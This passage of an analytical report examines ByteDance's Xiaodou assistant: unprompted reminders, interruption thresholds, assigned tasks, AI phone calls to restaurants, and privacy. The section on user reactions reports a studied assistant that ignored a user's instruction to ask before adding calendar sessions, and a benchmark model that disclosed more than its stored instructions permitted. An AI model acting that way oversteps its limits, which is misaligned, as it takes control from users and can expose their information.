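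These examples show that Xiaodou can produce useful messages, but not how often, because none of the reviewers counted the useful and useless ones. Ifanr, whose test was otherwise favourable, thought the pace and content of the unprompted messages needed work.

### Suggestions that wait for the user

The "Guess what you want" tab is a less intrusive form of proactive service. Users see its suggestions only when they open the tab, so a bad one doesn't interrupt them and takes only a moment to scroll past.

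Xiaodou's suggestions to Ifanr's reviewer included news about Nvidia's chief executive, a discussion among film-makers about the limits of AI in creative work, and an open course on the history of Chinese architecture. The film discussion suited the reviewer, who tests AI video tools and studies storyboards, and it had a button below it for further analysis. Xiaodou can also compare several options for a restaurant or weekend activity and find a time.

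Besides the truck-game suggestions, 科技狐's reviewer saw recent news stories and travel destinations from earlier searches. Old searches, like old documents, can lead Xiaodou to suggest things that are out of date, since someone who looked up a city in September may have finished the trip by November. On this page, though, the user can scroll past an outdated suggestion.

### Working out when the cat food runs out

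ByteDance's cat-food demonstration seems to rely on simple arithmetic. 紫牛新闻's summary of the video gives no bag size, so suppose the user opens a 5 kg bag and the cat eats 80 g a day. The bag lasts 5,000 ÷ 80 = 62.5 days. To leave a week for ordering, Xiaodou should ask about a new bag after 55 days, when about 600 g remain.

The table shows what happens if Xiaodou sends that reminder but one of its assumptions is wrong.

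| What is really happening | How long the bag lasts | Situation when the reminder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The cat eats 80 g a day, as assumed | 62 days | About a week's food left |
| The cat eats 60 g a day | 83 days | Four weeks' food left |
| The cat eats 100 g a day | 50 days | Bag empty for 5 days |
| The user opened the bag 10 days earlier than recorded | 62 days | Bag empty for 2 or 3 days |
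| A second cat arrives after 30 days and eats as much | 46 days | Bag empty for about 9 days |

Such errors are easy to make because an order on Douyin can show when someone bought a bag of cat food, but not when they opened it or whether they had another in the cupboard. In the demonstration, Xiaodou also sets the next reminder for the following month. If one cat eats 80 g a day from a 5 kg bag, that reminder would come when the bag was still half full.

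A late reminder is much worse than an early one, so the simplest protection is to ask sooner. If Xiaodou asked after 45 days, it would be in time in every case in the table, though only just if there were a second cat. But it would ask the owner of an ordinary cat, one that eats 80 g a day, when two and a half weeks' food remained.

The confirmation step can help here too. In the video, Xiaodou orders only after the user agrees, so an owner with plenty of food can refuse. If the owner adds that about 1.7 kg is left after 55 days, Xiaodou can calculate that the cat has eaten 3.3 kg, or 60 g a day, and time the next reminder correctly. ByteDance hasn't explained whether Xiaodou learns from such replies.

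### When a message is worth sending

When the user hasn't asked a question, Xiaodou has to guess both what to bring up and when. Many of the records it checks need no action, so even a low error rate can produce more useless messages than useful ones. Suppose Xiaodou checks 200 records a day, of which two deserve a message. A filter that catches both and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would send about ten useless messages along with the two useful ones.

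Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a good message helps and how much a bad one annoys. Let *b* be the time a useful message saves, *c* the time a useless one costs, and *p* the chance that the message is useful. On average, sending the message pays when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*,

which is the same as

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If a useful parcel reminder would save 20 minutes and a useless one would waste one minute, the reminder is worth sending when its chance of being useful is above 1/21, or about 5%. A video suggestion that would save only three minutes needs a chance above 25%. If the user is concentrating on something else and a useless interruption would waste 12 minutes, the thresholds rise to 37.5% for the parcel reminder and 80% for the video suggestion.

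By this standard, sending the message about the five images may even have been reasonable. If it could have saved half an hour on an active project and wasted five minutes on a finished one, a one-in-seven chance that the project was active would have been enough to justify it. Judging whether Xiaodou interrupts people too readily would therefore take a record of many messages, rather than one mistake.

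Unprompted suggestions go back at least to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked with Outlook. LookOut read each e-mail the user opened, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Its developers first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

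Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the program acts and whether the user wants help. In the formula above, *b* is the difference in value between acting and not acting when the user wants help, and *c* is the difference when the user doesn't. The threshold is the probability that the user wants help at which acting and doing nothing have the same expected value. Horvitz noted that the threshold rises as the user becomes more absorbed in another task.

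LookOut could also ask the user before acting. Suppose that ordering cat food without permission saves ten minutes if the user wants it and wastes 30 if the user has to return it, while asking first saves nine minutes or wastes one. Asking is then better than doing nothing when the chance that the user wants the food is above 10%, and ordering without asking is better than asking only when that chance is above about 97%. With figures like these, an assistant should nearly always ask before it spends money.

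Horvitz found that people reading a longer e-mail preferred to wait longer before accepting help, so LookOut also delayed its offer according to the length of the message. *PRISM* (2026), a recent version of the approach, separates the probability that someone needs help from the probability that they will accept it. In the case of the sleep advice, a tired person may well need an early night but not want a phone to recommend one.

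The formula treats each message separately, so it doesn't account for the cumulative effect of useless ones. At a threshold of 5%, Xiaodou could send nearly 20 useless messages for each useful one and the formula would still show a net benefit, although most people would have turned off its notifications long before that.

### How well current models judge the moment

Recent experiments suggest that AI models offer help too often. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students. They showed models the preceding five minutes of activity and asked whether the user needed help at that point. The most accurate model, DeepSeek V3.2, was right 64.4% of the time. It offered help at 81% of the moments when users needed it, but only 61% of its offers came at such moments.

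Those figures imply that people needed help at about half of the moments in the test, and that DeepSeek V3.2 also offered it at about 52% of the moments when they didn't. For another model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, this false-alarm rate was about 91%, so it offered help almost regardless of what the user was doing. Both rates are higher than they would be over a whole day, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult moments and left out idle periods. But in ordinary life people need help at far fewer than half of all moments, so even a much lower false-alarm rate could mean that most messages are useless.

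Training a small Llama model on 741 real examples raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 74.0%, while the same number of artificial examples raised it only to 62.1%. If ByteDance records which messages beta users act on or dismiss, it could train on those records in a similar way.

Newer models do better but still tend to do too much. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models simulated e-mail, calendars, chats, contacts and wallets, along with databases and files to search. At various points in 400 scenarios, a model could stay silent, send a reminder, prepare something or carry out an action. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 of the responses and accepted 72.9% of those from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 69.8% of those from Claude Opus 5.5.

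Of the responses that the annotators rejected, 61.2% came too early or went too far, which is about 27% of all responses. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed silent about 30% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro stepped in 29 percentage points more often than Flash at 623 moments common to both, and the annotators accepted its responses 15 percentage points less often. A larger Qwen model also stepped in much more often than a smaller, older one, but its acceptance rate was 14 percentage points higher.

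Annotators also accepted a larger share of reminders when the model had read relevant files or database records (59.0%) than when it hadn't (40.8%). This supports Xiaodou's practice of looking through documents before sending a message, even though that practice failed in the Phoenix test. Pei and colleagues designed each scenario so that the stored evidence was enough to decide what to do, whereas the Phoenix reviewer's document left out the most important fact.

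Models also made subtler mistakes about what they were permitted to share. In one family scenario, the stored instructions allowed a message with only the words "kitchen sneakers". One model sent just those words, while Claude Opus 5.5, which had read the same restriction, added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning. The annotator judged this excessive. Extra detail usually makes a reminder more useful, but in a message to someone else it can reveal more than the user agreed to.

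### How people react to unrequested help

Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, asked 30 students and professionals to judge written accounts of an assistant's behaviour. In one account, a language student had told the assistant to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. The assistant asked first on the second day, but on the fourth it added a suitable session and a reminder without asking, then reported what it had done. The details were correct and there were no scheduling conflicts.

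Trust still fell sharply in accounts of this kind, by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale, when the assistant stopped respecting the user's wishes, and it rose by only 1.27 when the assistant started respecting them again. In accounts where the assistant behaved well, then badly, then well again, average trust began at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43. A bad intervention therefore also reduces the value of later ones, because a person who has lost trust may ignore a good reminder.

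Only 26.7% of the participants would accept correct help that competed with what they were doing, but 97.8% would accept help prepared overnight even if it needed correcting in the morning. The situations were hypothetical, and people may behave differently with their own assistant. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that Xiaodou should save most of its suggestions for a quiet moment, as its suggestions page already does.

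In a smaller study, *ProAgent* (2025), 20 participants tried a working assistant that drew on information about their surroundings. Eighteen had never used a proactive assistant. Several liked its suggestions about where or what to eat, because they found it hard to decide. They were less keen on comparison systems that often asked whether they needed help without offering anything useful. This qualifies the case for asking first. A specific message such as "Your parcel is still at the collection point" is better than "Would you like help with your deliveries?"

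Even a high acceptance rate can be misleading, because an assistant could get nearly every message accepted by sending only reminders of things people were about to do anyway. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that tests should also check whether the user authorised an action, whether it can be undone, and what would have happened without it.

### Who keeps the records up to date

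Xiaodou first advised marking finished projects and clearing out old memories, and later said the Phoenix reviewer should also label each item with its status and archive information regularly. The reviewer objected that an assistant was supposed to manage the work, but now the user needed a system for managing the assistant. The objection is strong because this upkeep takes away from any time the reminders save.

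Horvitz's LookOut handled part of this work by watching what people did. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading an e-mail, the program saved that e-mail as an example of one that called for scheduling. Xiaodou could similarly treat a reply such as "that's finished" as a correction to both the reminder and its record of the project. The Phoenix test lasted about a day, too short to show whether Xiaodou stops mentioning a project once the user has said it is done.

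## Tasks the user assigns

When a user assigns a task, Xiaodou doesn't have to judge whether the matter deserves attention, which is the hardest part of an unprompted reminder. It still has to act at the right time. Depending on the task, that may be immediately, at a fixed time, when something changes, or on a series of dates that serve a long-term goal.

The table lists the main examples from ByteDance's demonstration video and the early tests, apart from phone calls and the cat food order.

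| Task | What starts it | Source | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a file by four o'clock | Fixed time | ByteDance's video | Shown as completed |
| Watch the price of a product on Douyin | Condition | Ifanr's test | Set up, no alert reported |
| Watch for concert tickets | Condition | Template seen by Ifanr | No alert reported |
| Lose 8 kg in three months | Long-term goal | ByteDance's video | Shown as a daily plan |
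| Sleep and exercise better | Long-term goal | Ifanr's test | Set up, first report not yet due |
| List Douyin videos and summarise research | User's request | Phoenix's test | Completed |
| Send a manuscript to an editor | User's request | Test relayed by ITBear | Completed |
| Plan a trip to a conference | User's request | Test relayed by ITBear | Reached the ticket purchase |

In the first days of the beta, testers saw Xiaodou finish tasks it could start immediately, but for tasks that wait for a date or an event, they mostly saw the setup.

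### A file due at four o'clock

In the video, a user tells Xiaodou to send out the final version of some material by four that afternoon. Xiaodou gives a reminder and then sends the material on time, according to 紫牛新闻. Besides keeping to the time, which is easy for software, Xiaodou has to find the file, identify the recipient and decide which version is final. That version could change if a colleague saves a correction at 3:55.

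The reminder could prevent a mistake if it named the file and the recipient, but the user might be in a meeting and not answer. Xiaodou would then either miss the deadline or send an unchecked file. If the file is going to a colleague, sending it is probably better, since a corrected copy can soon follow. If it is a bid that can be submitted only once, waiting may be safer. 紫牛新闻's summary of the video mentions the reminder but no request for approval.

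An unnamed tester cited by ITBear gave Xiaodou a similar task with no deadline, asking it to send a manuscript to the chief editor with a covering note. Xiaodou used Feishu's document and message functions, confirmed the recipient and sent it. ITBear notes that Doubao Work can already do this inside Feishu, and that one successful run doesn't show whether Xiaodou would choose correctly among several documents with the same name.

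### Watching for a price or a ticket sale

When Ifanr's reviewer asked Xiaodou to watch for a price cut on Douyin, Xiaodou first asked for the product, the specification and the target price. The specification matters because one online listing often covers several versions, and the price at the top may be for the cheapest one. Without the specification, someone waiting for a wireless mouse could get an alert about the wired one.

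科技狐 found that price watching covers only Douyin's shop. An alert therefore means that the product has reached the user's target price on Douyin, but another shop may already have been selling it for less. The reviewer, who was waiting for a good price on a mouse, wished that the feature covered every shopping platform.

The launch reports don't specify how often Xiaodou checks a price, which affects whether it catches short sales. If a discount lasts *w* hours and Xiaodou checks every *T* hours, its chance of catching the discount is *w*/*T*, or 100% if *w* is at least *T*. If it checked every six hours, it would catch a two-hour sale only one time in three. Checking hourly would catch every such sale but take six times as many checks.

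Concert tickets are harder to watch than prices because Xiaodou has to interpret an announcement rather than compare a number with a target. It must recognise that a notice concerns the right singer and city, and that it announces a sale rather than repeating a rumour. Tickets for a popular concert can sell out in minutes, so an alert when the organiser announces the sale date is much more useful than one when the sale opens. Ifanr describes alerts for new concert dates as well as for ticket announcements, and these would often give users time to prepare.

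The concert alert is one of several ready-made templates that Ifanr found. Others track policy announcements or share prices, produce an industry briefing, or compile a weekly report from Feishu. Users can change when a task runs and what triggers it.

### Goals that take months

Xiaodou has to break a goal such as losing weight into smaller tasks because there is no single moment at which it should act. In ByteDance's video, it turns "lose 8 kg in three months" into a daily calorie record and reminders about steps.

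Losing eight kilograms in 13 weeks means losing about 0.6 kg a week. By a common rule of thumb, a kilogram of body fat stores about 7,700 kilocalories, so the user must eat about 680 kilocalories a day less than they burn. Walking alone is unlikely to make up that difference for most people, so the food record matters more than the step count. Xiaodou can follow the steps automatically because a phone counts them, but the user usually has to report meals.

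The plan would also need to change over time, because people burn less energy as they lose weight. The published accounts of the video don't mention weigh-ins or adjustments.

Ifanr's reviewer set up a goal of this kind. Xiaodou asked a few multiple-choice questions, and the reviewer and Xiaodou agreed on going to sleep before 11:30 p.m., getting up around 7:30 a.m. and exercising at least three times a week. Xiaodou would write a health report every Monday at 9 a.m. The task appeared on its own card in the "Help you follow up" tab, with the goal, the schedule and the latest progress. The reviewer could change the task by talking to Xiaodou.

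The review came out on a Tuesday, the day the beta opened and six days before the first report was due. The report's quality would depend on how reliably the reviewer gave the daily spoken summaries, since Xiaodou would have no other information. A user who forgot the summary on nights they stayed up late would get a flattering report.

### The table of 24 videos

The most substantial job Xiaodou finished in the early tests was a table of 24 Douyin videos in Feishu, another ByteDance app. Phoenix's reviewer received it after a little over ten minutes, along with a summary of research on personal agents. According to Xiaodou, the table also included a keyword board and a dashboard summarizing the data.

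Doing this by hand would have meant switching between the apps, copying each video's link, author, title, and like and comment counts, and sorting the entries. At two minutes a video, that would have taken 48 minutes, before any work on the research summary. Xiaodou took ten minutes and needed almost none of the reviewer's attention.

The article shows that Xiaodou delivered the files but gives less evidence of their quality. It doesn't report whether anyone checked the 24 records against the videos, or whether Xiaodou missed any others in the Douyin history. Omissions would be especially hard to notice, because a table with 24 correct rows looks complete even if it should have 30.

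The reviewer complained of shallow work on a different task, assessing successful videos and their own Douyin account. The difference makes sense because filling in a table mostly means copying facts that the connector supplies, while explaining a video's success requires some editorial judgement and viewing figures that the connector left out.

Even a good table was awkward to use on a phone. The reviewer would have preferred cards with video topics, short data summaries and results that open with a tap, and would have kept the full table in Feishu for later work on a computer.

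### What the user has to confirm

ByteDance's clearest example of confirmation is the cat food order in its video. None of the early reviewers describes Xiaodou buying something on Douyin, so there is no independent account of what the confirmation screen contains or whether the user approves the payment separately.

The closest available test is a conference trip described by ITBear. The tester said only that they wanted to attend a robotics conference in Ma'anshan the following month. Xiaodou looked up the venue, compared ways of getting there, recommended nearby hotels and moved on to buying a ticket, so the tester didn't have to switch between apps for search, maps, hotels and tickets. ITBear's summary says Xiaodou completed the purchase inside the app, but the full article only describes it reaching the purchase step, so it is unclear whether the purchase went through.

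Confirmation is useful only if the user knows what they are agreeing to. Suppose Xiaodou asks "Shall I buy more?" and the user says yes, expecting last month's 5 kg bag for 200 yuan. If the usual seller has run out, Xiaodou might choose another seller at 230 yuan, or a smaller bag at the old price. Xiaodou could prevent the misunderstanding by stating the product, size, seller and total price in its question, and asking again if any of them changed.

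ITBear proposes dividing permission by action as well as by app. Checking a price, adding a product to the basket, paying, reading a Feishu document and messaging a contact would each need separate approval. This is a good principle for actions that are hard to reverse, but asking at every step would soon make using the assistant slower than doing the errand by hand. Users could reasonably approve all price checks once and each payment individually.

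ByteDance says users can change or pause a continuing task on the task page. Pausing a price watch prevents future alerts, but pausing can't recall a sent message or cancel an order. ITBear says it still needs to be clear to users how failed tasks are undone and how sent messages and orders are tracked.

### Several tasks in one conversation

Xiaodou can work on more than one task at a time. While it was summarising the research documents, the Phoenix reviewer asked it to make the Douyin table, then kept chatting with it about its memory and how it might analyse the account. The reviewer also asked whether a new task would interrupt an earlier one.

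Xiaodou replied that tasks already in the background run independently and in parallel, and that it may handle a new message first and then return to what it was doing. ByteDance hasn't confirmed this explanation, but it fits what happened, since both jobs finished while the conversation continued.

The trouble began when the results came back, because questions, answers and finished files all appeared in one stream of messages, in order of arrival. The two files arrived after the reviewer had moved on to another subject, and further conversation pushed them up the screen. To find the table later, the reviewer had to scroll back through unrelated messages. A chat works well as a record of one discussion, but someone looking for a file remembers which job it belonged to and probably not what they were chatting about when it arrived.

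The separate task page helped only partly. According to the reviewer, long-term tasks, one-off research, passing ideas and reusable results did not all appear there. Long answers took a lot of scrolling because each screen showed little information and the floating Doubao character sometimes covered the text.

When the reviewer described these problems, Xiaodou's advice included specifying in advance what form each result should take and keeping long-term tasks apart from casual discussion. The reviewer's own proposals put more of the work on ByteDance:

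- Keep the chat for giving instructions, but organise progress, questions awaiting an answer, finished work and long-term goals more clearly outside it.
- Use the phone for requests, reminders and confirmations.
- Use a computer for complicated material, for managing several tasks and for reading full results.

A list of questions awaiting the user's answer seems particularly valuable, because a question about a file due at four o'clock is useless if the user finds it at five. A finished table can stay in the chat until someone looks for it.

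### The model and where the tasks run

Press reports of ByteDance's launch statements don't identify the model behind Xiaodou. 中财网's *字节小豆公测启动 个人Agent落地加速生态优势凸显* (2026), a brief from a financial news site, cites an analysts' note that counts ByteDance's Seed models among Xiaodou's strengths but doesn't specify a version. A Seed model is the obvious candidate, since ByteDance uses its own models in Doubao. Xiaodou might also use several models, with a cheap one for routine checks and a stronger one for research.

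The launch reports don't state whether tasks run on the phone or on ByteDance's servers. The testers' experience points mainly to servers. 科技狐 found that Xiaodou makes phone calls from its own service, not from the user's phone. A price watch also has to keep working when the app is closed, which is difficult on an iPhone because Apple restricts what apps can do in the background. Some work must still begin on the phone, where the text messages and Apple Health data are.

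If the task runs on a server, it can send the four o'clock file even when the phone's battery is flat, provided the file is already online. If the task depends on the phone, a flat battery could make it miss the deadline.

### How reliably agents finish everyday tasks

Long tasks are difficult partly because small chances of error accumulate. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, it completes the task correctly only 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of the time. At 99.5% per step, the figure rises to 90%. These figures apply if a single mistake spoils the result, so an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better.

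*VitaBench*, which researchers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan published in 2025, tested errands similar to those ByteDance advertises. Agents had 66 software tools for handling simulated food delivery, restaurant visits and travel bookings, while a simulated user gave incomplete instructions or changed its mind. The best models at the time completed about 30% of the tasks that combined several of these areas and fewer than half of those within a single area.

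Those scores are now a poor guide to how often Xiaodou succeeds. The gap between the two kinds of task is more likely to have lasted, because an error in one area can spoil the next. For example, a wrong venue can lead to a hotel in the wrong district. The *HALO* test of unprompted help is more recent, but it measured whether a model chose a suitable action at one moment, which is easier than completing a long errand.

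Repeated tasks need consistency as well. *τ-bench* (2024), by Shunyu Yao, Noah Shinn and colleagues, tested agents on simulated customers who wanted to return or exchange goods, and ran each task several times. GPT-4o, now a very old model, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on only about 25% of the tasks. If every attempt had had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%, so the agent evidently handled some tasks reliably and others badly. If Xiaodou behaves similarly, a weekly report that has been right for a month will probably stay right, but that is weak evidence that Xiaodou will handle a different task reliably.

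ITBear suggests a better test of Xiaodou than a single successful demonstration. Testers would repeat the same set of tasks while adding an incorrect document, two contacts with similar names, a fully booked hotel or a sudden change of date. They would record how often Xiaodou finished, needed correction from the user or did the wrong thing, and whether it recovered. They would also note whether it asked about the problem, carried on or substituted a different answer without saying so.

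## Phone calls to shops and restaurants

Unlike filling in a Feishu table, a phone call requires the cooperation of someone who never chose to use Xiaodou. In the early tests, staff hung up on two of the five calls that Xiaodou placed.

### From request to result

The testers' accounts and the launch reports give this sequence:

1. **Request.** The user names a business or describes the errand. In ByteDance's video, according to 紫牛新闻, the user wants to know whether a restaurant has seats for four, what a meal costs and what parking costs.
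2. **Check.** Xiaodou makes sure that it may call this type of business. According to Ifanr, it also verifies the business's details before calling.
3. **Dialling.** The call goes out from Xiaodou's own service, not the user's phone.
4. **Notice.** In Phoenix's test, Xiaodou began by announcing that the call came from Doubao, that AI generated what it said and that it was recording.
5. **Questions.** Xiaodou confirms that it has reached the right place, asks its questions and adapts to the answers.
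6. **Report.** The user gets the result, a recording and a transcript. If the call fails, Xiaodou still reports what happened and gives the business's number, so that the user can ring it, as 科技狐 found.

The transcript is more useful here than in most tasks because the user can check whether the restaurant promised a table or only said it usually has space.

### Which calls it makes

According to 紫牛新闻, Xiaodou can call restaurants, hotels, shops and similar services, but not overseas or private numbers. Ifanr also lists parcel collection, repairs, cleaning and travel bookings. Users can't enter a number themselves.

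These limits make the feature harder to abuse. If Xiaodou accepted any number, someone could use it to pester a former partner or a neighbour. But the limits also exclude some legitimate calls, such as one to a plumber whose number the user has on a card but whose business Xiaodou can't verify.

The calling feature covers less than "similar services" might suggest. When the Phoenix reviewer asked for the price and timetable of adult swimming lessons at a nearby pool, Xiaodou refused, saying it did not handle enquiries about skills courses, enrolment or course comparisons.

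### The published tests

The table covers four reviewers' attempts. One reviewer, an unnamed technology blogger, called the hotpot chain Haidilao, according to *两个AI打电话“唠嗑订海底捞”火上热搜* (朱, 2026), a report for the Hangzhou newspaper City Express (都市快报).

| Tester | Request | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ifanr | A table for two or three at 6 p.m. | Staff answered the questions in a call of about 54 seconds | No booking needed, just turn up |
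| Phoenix | Price and timetable of swimming lessons | Xiaodou refused to call | None |
| Phoenix | Whether a restaurant takes phone bookings for two | Staff hung up as Xiaodou was confirming the restaurant's name | None |
| 科技狐 | Whether a restaurant needs a booking and accepts a group-buying voucher | Staff hung up on discovering that the caller was an AI | None |
| 科技狐 | A second restaurant, after the first hung up | Someone picked up but didn't speak | None |
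| Blogger, reported by 朱 | A table for five at Haidilao at 6 p.m. | Another AI system answered | Table booked |

Five calls are too few to estimate Xiaodou's success rate. Two of them worked, and even if the five were a random sample of its calls, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 85%. They aren't a random sample. The Haidilao call became news because two machines were talking to each other, and an ordinary failed call would have attracted much less attention.

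The three test calls that failed did so early, before Xiaodou could have misunderstood a question. Xiaodou coped well in the two calls that continued, and Ifanr's reviewer praised how it responded to what the restaurant actually said.

The Haidilao system asked several times whether the customer wanted a private room or a table in the main hall. Xiaodou replied that either would do and asked whether there was any space. The answer was sensible but not always safe, since some restaurants set a minimum spend for private rooms. Users who care about such details can include them in the request.

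### Why staff hang up

The Phoenix reviewer asked why a business should take these calls. A customer would happily have an assistant ring ten restaurants about a table and then choose one. The other nine would have spent time on the phone for nothing. If many people did this, businesses could have much more work for the same number of customers.

Phoning shops or restaurants is tedious, so a person has reason to stop after two or three calls, but asking Xiaodou to make ten takes almost no effort. None of the published tests involved calling that many places at once, but Ifanr describes Xiaodou comparing several restaurants, calling them and summarising the answers. Alibaba's assistant Qianwen Go had also opened a calling feature to all its users shortly before, according to 朱, so restaurants may soon get such calls from several companies' assistants.

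The problem seems real but modest for restaurants, by a rough estimate. Suppose that a call takes one minute for an employee paid 30 yuan an hour, so it costs 0.50 yuan, and that a booking brings a profit of 100 yuan. If the customer picks one of ten restaurants at random, each call is worth 10 yuan on average to the restaurant that answers it, which is 20 times what it costs to answer.

The restaurants as a group do worse, since the customer was going to eat at one of them anyway. Together they spend 5 yuan on calls to win one 100-yuan profit, when one call might have been enough. The loss is small, but it would be larger during the dinner rush, when a minute on the phone keeps other customers waiting. It could be much larger for repairs. If ten firms each spend ten minutes discussing a broken boiler, they use 100 minutes of skilled workers' time to win one job.

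Suspicion explains the hang-ups in the tests better. As the Phoenix reviewer also pointed out, many people assume that an unknown machine voice is selling something or attempting fraud. If only one in 50 machine-voiced calls came from a real customer, the chance of a booking would fall from 10% to 0.2%. Such a call would then be worth 0.20 yuan on average, less than a minute's conversation costs.

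Ten seconds of listening would still cost only about 0.08 yuan, so it would be worth finding out what the caller wants. But when Xiaodou called a restaurant for the Phoenix reviewer, it used the first seconds to give the notice, exchange greetings and ask for the restaurant's name, none of which showed that there was a customer. The waiter who hung up lost no business, because the reviewer had told Xiaodou only to ask about bookings, not to make one.

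### Meta's human callers

Meta ran into the same suspicion with Muse. It tried using people instead, according to *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters report based on internal company posts.

Meta's employees began testing phone calls in August 2026, and the company gradually gave the feature to users in the days after Muse's launch. One employee who tried to reach an insurance company reported that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI." In mid-September, Meta switched on a "human concierge" for half its employees, which let Muse pass a request to a trained contractor who would make the call and complete the errand. Employees who objected could join an opt-out group.

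A vice-president in Meta's AI division wrote that human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests. The vice-president said only that the AI's rate was lower, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It is also unclear what Meta counted as a success. Still, if the figures are roughly right, businesses were willing to handle these errands when they heard a human voice. This supports the view that distrust of the caller matters more than the burden of answering.

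Some employees also feared that a software bug could expose users' private information to the human contractors making the calls. Another employee, who had asked Muse to negotiate an internet bill, found in the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference. The vice-president apologised, admitted that Meta should have given proper disclosures before starting, and said the company had temporarily withdrawn the feature. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that employees' response had been overwhelmingly positive and that the test was meant to find such problems before a public release.

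The arrangement also put Muse's reputation at risk. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, quoted a warning that it could make Meta's AI look too weak to manage without people. Facebook had used a similar arrangement about a decade earlier when it tested an assistant called M. Media reports later estimated that humans did around 70% of M's tasks.

字母榜 (2026) wrote in *“中国Muse”过不了豆包*, a Chinese commentary published in October, that the American agents had introduced human callers because businesses hung up so often. This overstates what Meta did, since Reuters described a test among employees that the company had already withdrawn. Meta later returned to AI calls. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* on 12 November that paying subscribers could use Muse to make appointments and reservations and to wait on hold.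 According to 朱, AI now handles these calls by itself.

Using human callers also wouldn't solve ByteDance's problem of calling ten restaurants to make one booking. Restaurant staff would stay on the line longer, but nine of the ten restaurants would still get no booking.

### What Chinese rules require

ByteDance could probably reduce hang-ups by giving Xiaodou a more natural voice and leaving out the notice, but China's Provisions on Deep Synthesis, in force since January 2023, require providers to label synthetic voices prominently when they might confuse or mislead the public. A convincing synthetic voice talking to a waiter on the phone seems a clear example.

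More detailed rules, the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, took effect on 1 September 2025. For audio, they call for a spoken notice or a rhythmic signal at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle. The accompanying national standard defines the signal as the Morse code for "AI" (short-long, short-short). Audio files also need a hidden label in their metadata, which would matter if users could export Xiaodou's recordings.

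Xiaodou's spoken opening is the kind of notice both sets of rules describe, although neither was written with an assistant phoning a restaurant in mind. A restaurant worker answering the phone can't see a written label.

The rules on unwanted calls fit Xiaodou less well, because they mainly protect consumers from businesses. Regulations in force since July 2024 forbid businesses from making commercial calls to consumers without their consent. Xiaodou instead calls businesses on behalf of consumers, using numbers the businesses publish for customers to ring. The Civil Code also protects people from phone calls that disturb their private lives, but this protection would matter much more if Xiaodou could ring private numbers.

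China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires phone companies to transmit genuine caller numbers and block disguised ones. This could help ByteDance, because if Xiaodou always called from the same few numbers, restaurants could learn to recognise them, as they do with delivery services' numbers. The testers don't report what number the restaurants saw.

### Making the calls worth answering

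The labelling rules allow some freedom in wording. Xiaodou could open with "I'm Doubao's AI assistant, calling for a customer who wants a table for four at six tonight. I'm recording this call." This takes about as long as the existing notice and gives the waiter a reason to stay on the line. Xiaodou did tell Haidilao at the start that it was booking for someone, but a machine answered that call, so there was no suspicion to overcome. A scammer could use the same sentence, so the wording would work best if the call also came from a number that restaurants recognise.

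Calling restaurants one at a time would avoid most of the waste. Suppose the user lists ten restaurants, each with a 50% chance of a free table. If Xiaodou rings them in order of preference, stops at the first success and never makes more than three calls, it finds a table 87.5% of the time with an average of 1.75 calls. Ringing all ten would raise the chance to 99.9%, but would take more than five times as many calls. On a busy Saturday, when restaurants tend to fill up together, Xiaodou would more often fail to find a table within three calls. The limit also suits bookings better than price comparisons, which need several answers. ByteDance has not announced such a limit.

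The Phoenix reviewer preferred connecting assistants directly to businesses' booking and stock systems to having them phone. Checking ten restaurants would then take up none of their staff's time. 字母榜 argues that Chinese assistants can already reach many businesses this way, through the agents of local-service platforms. But a booking system provides only the information it was built to provide, so it may show a free table for four but not whether there is room beside it for a pram.

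The AI system that spoke to Xiaodou comes from 星语智能, a Hangzhou company, and answers the booking lines of more than 600 Haidilao restaurants. The company's chief executive told 朱 that the system already gets frequent calls from other companies' AI systems, which check whether a branch is open or confirm details of its services. She thinks two AI systems can sometimes talk more smoothly than two people, because each has a clear goal and neither gets distracted by noise. Her company sells one of the two systems, but a table booking is a good example for her argument, since it needs only a branch, a time, a number of people and a few preferences.

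The ten-restaurants problem nearly disappears for a chain that has an AI system answering its phones, because an extra call costs it very little. A small family restaurant is less likely to have such a system or to take bookings online. A call there would be most useful to the customer, but the person who answers may also be serving tables.

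## Privacy and security

Xiaodou had to read one reviewer's text messages to detect a missed parcel, and it had to open files in a company's Feishu account to remind another reviewer about five missing images. Xiaodou's privacy policy and user agreement partly determine what ByteDance may do with such data, but neither the launch reports nor the early tests describe the terms of either document. It is therefore unclear where and for how long ByteDance keeps the data Xiaodou reads, whether it trains models on that data, and whether disconnecting an app also deletes the data already collected from it.

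Doubao's terms are not a safe substitute for Xiaodou's, because a chatbot doesn't need to search someone's messages in the background. 范 (2026) reported in *豆包手机助手消费者版本发布* that ByteDance has published a privacy and security white paper, but it covers a different product, the Doubao Phone Assistant. Its principles are to collect only what is reasonable and necessary and to leave control to the user. Apple requires every app in its store to link to a privacy policy, so iPhone owners can read Xiaodou's before they look for an invitation code.

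### What the law requires of the policy

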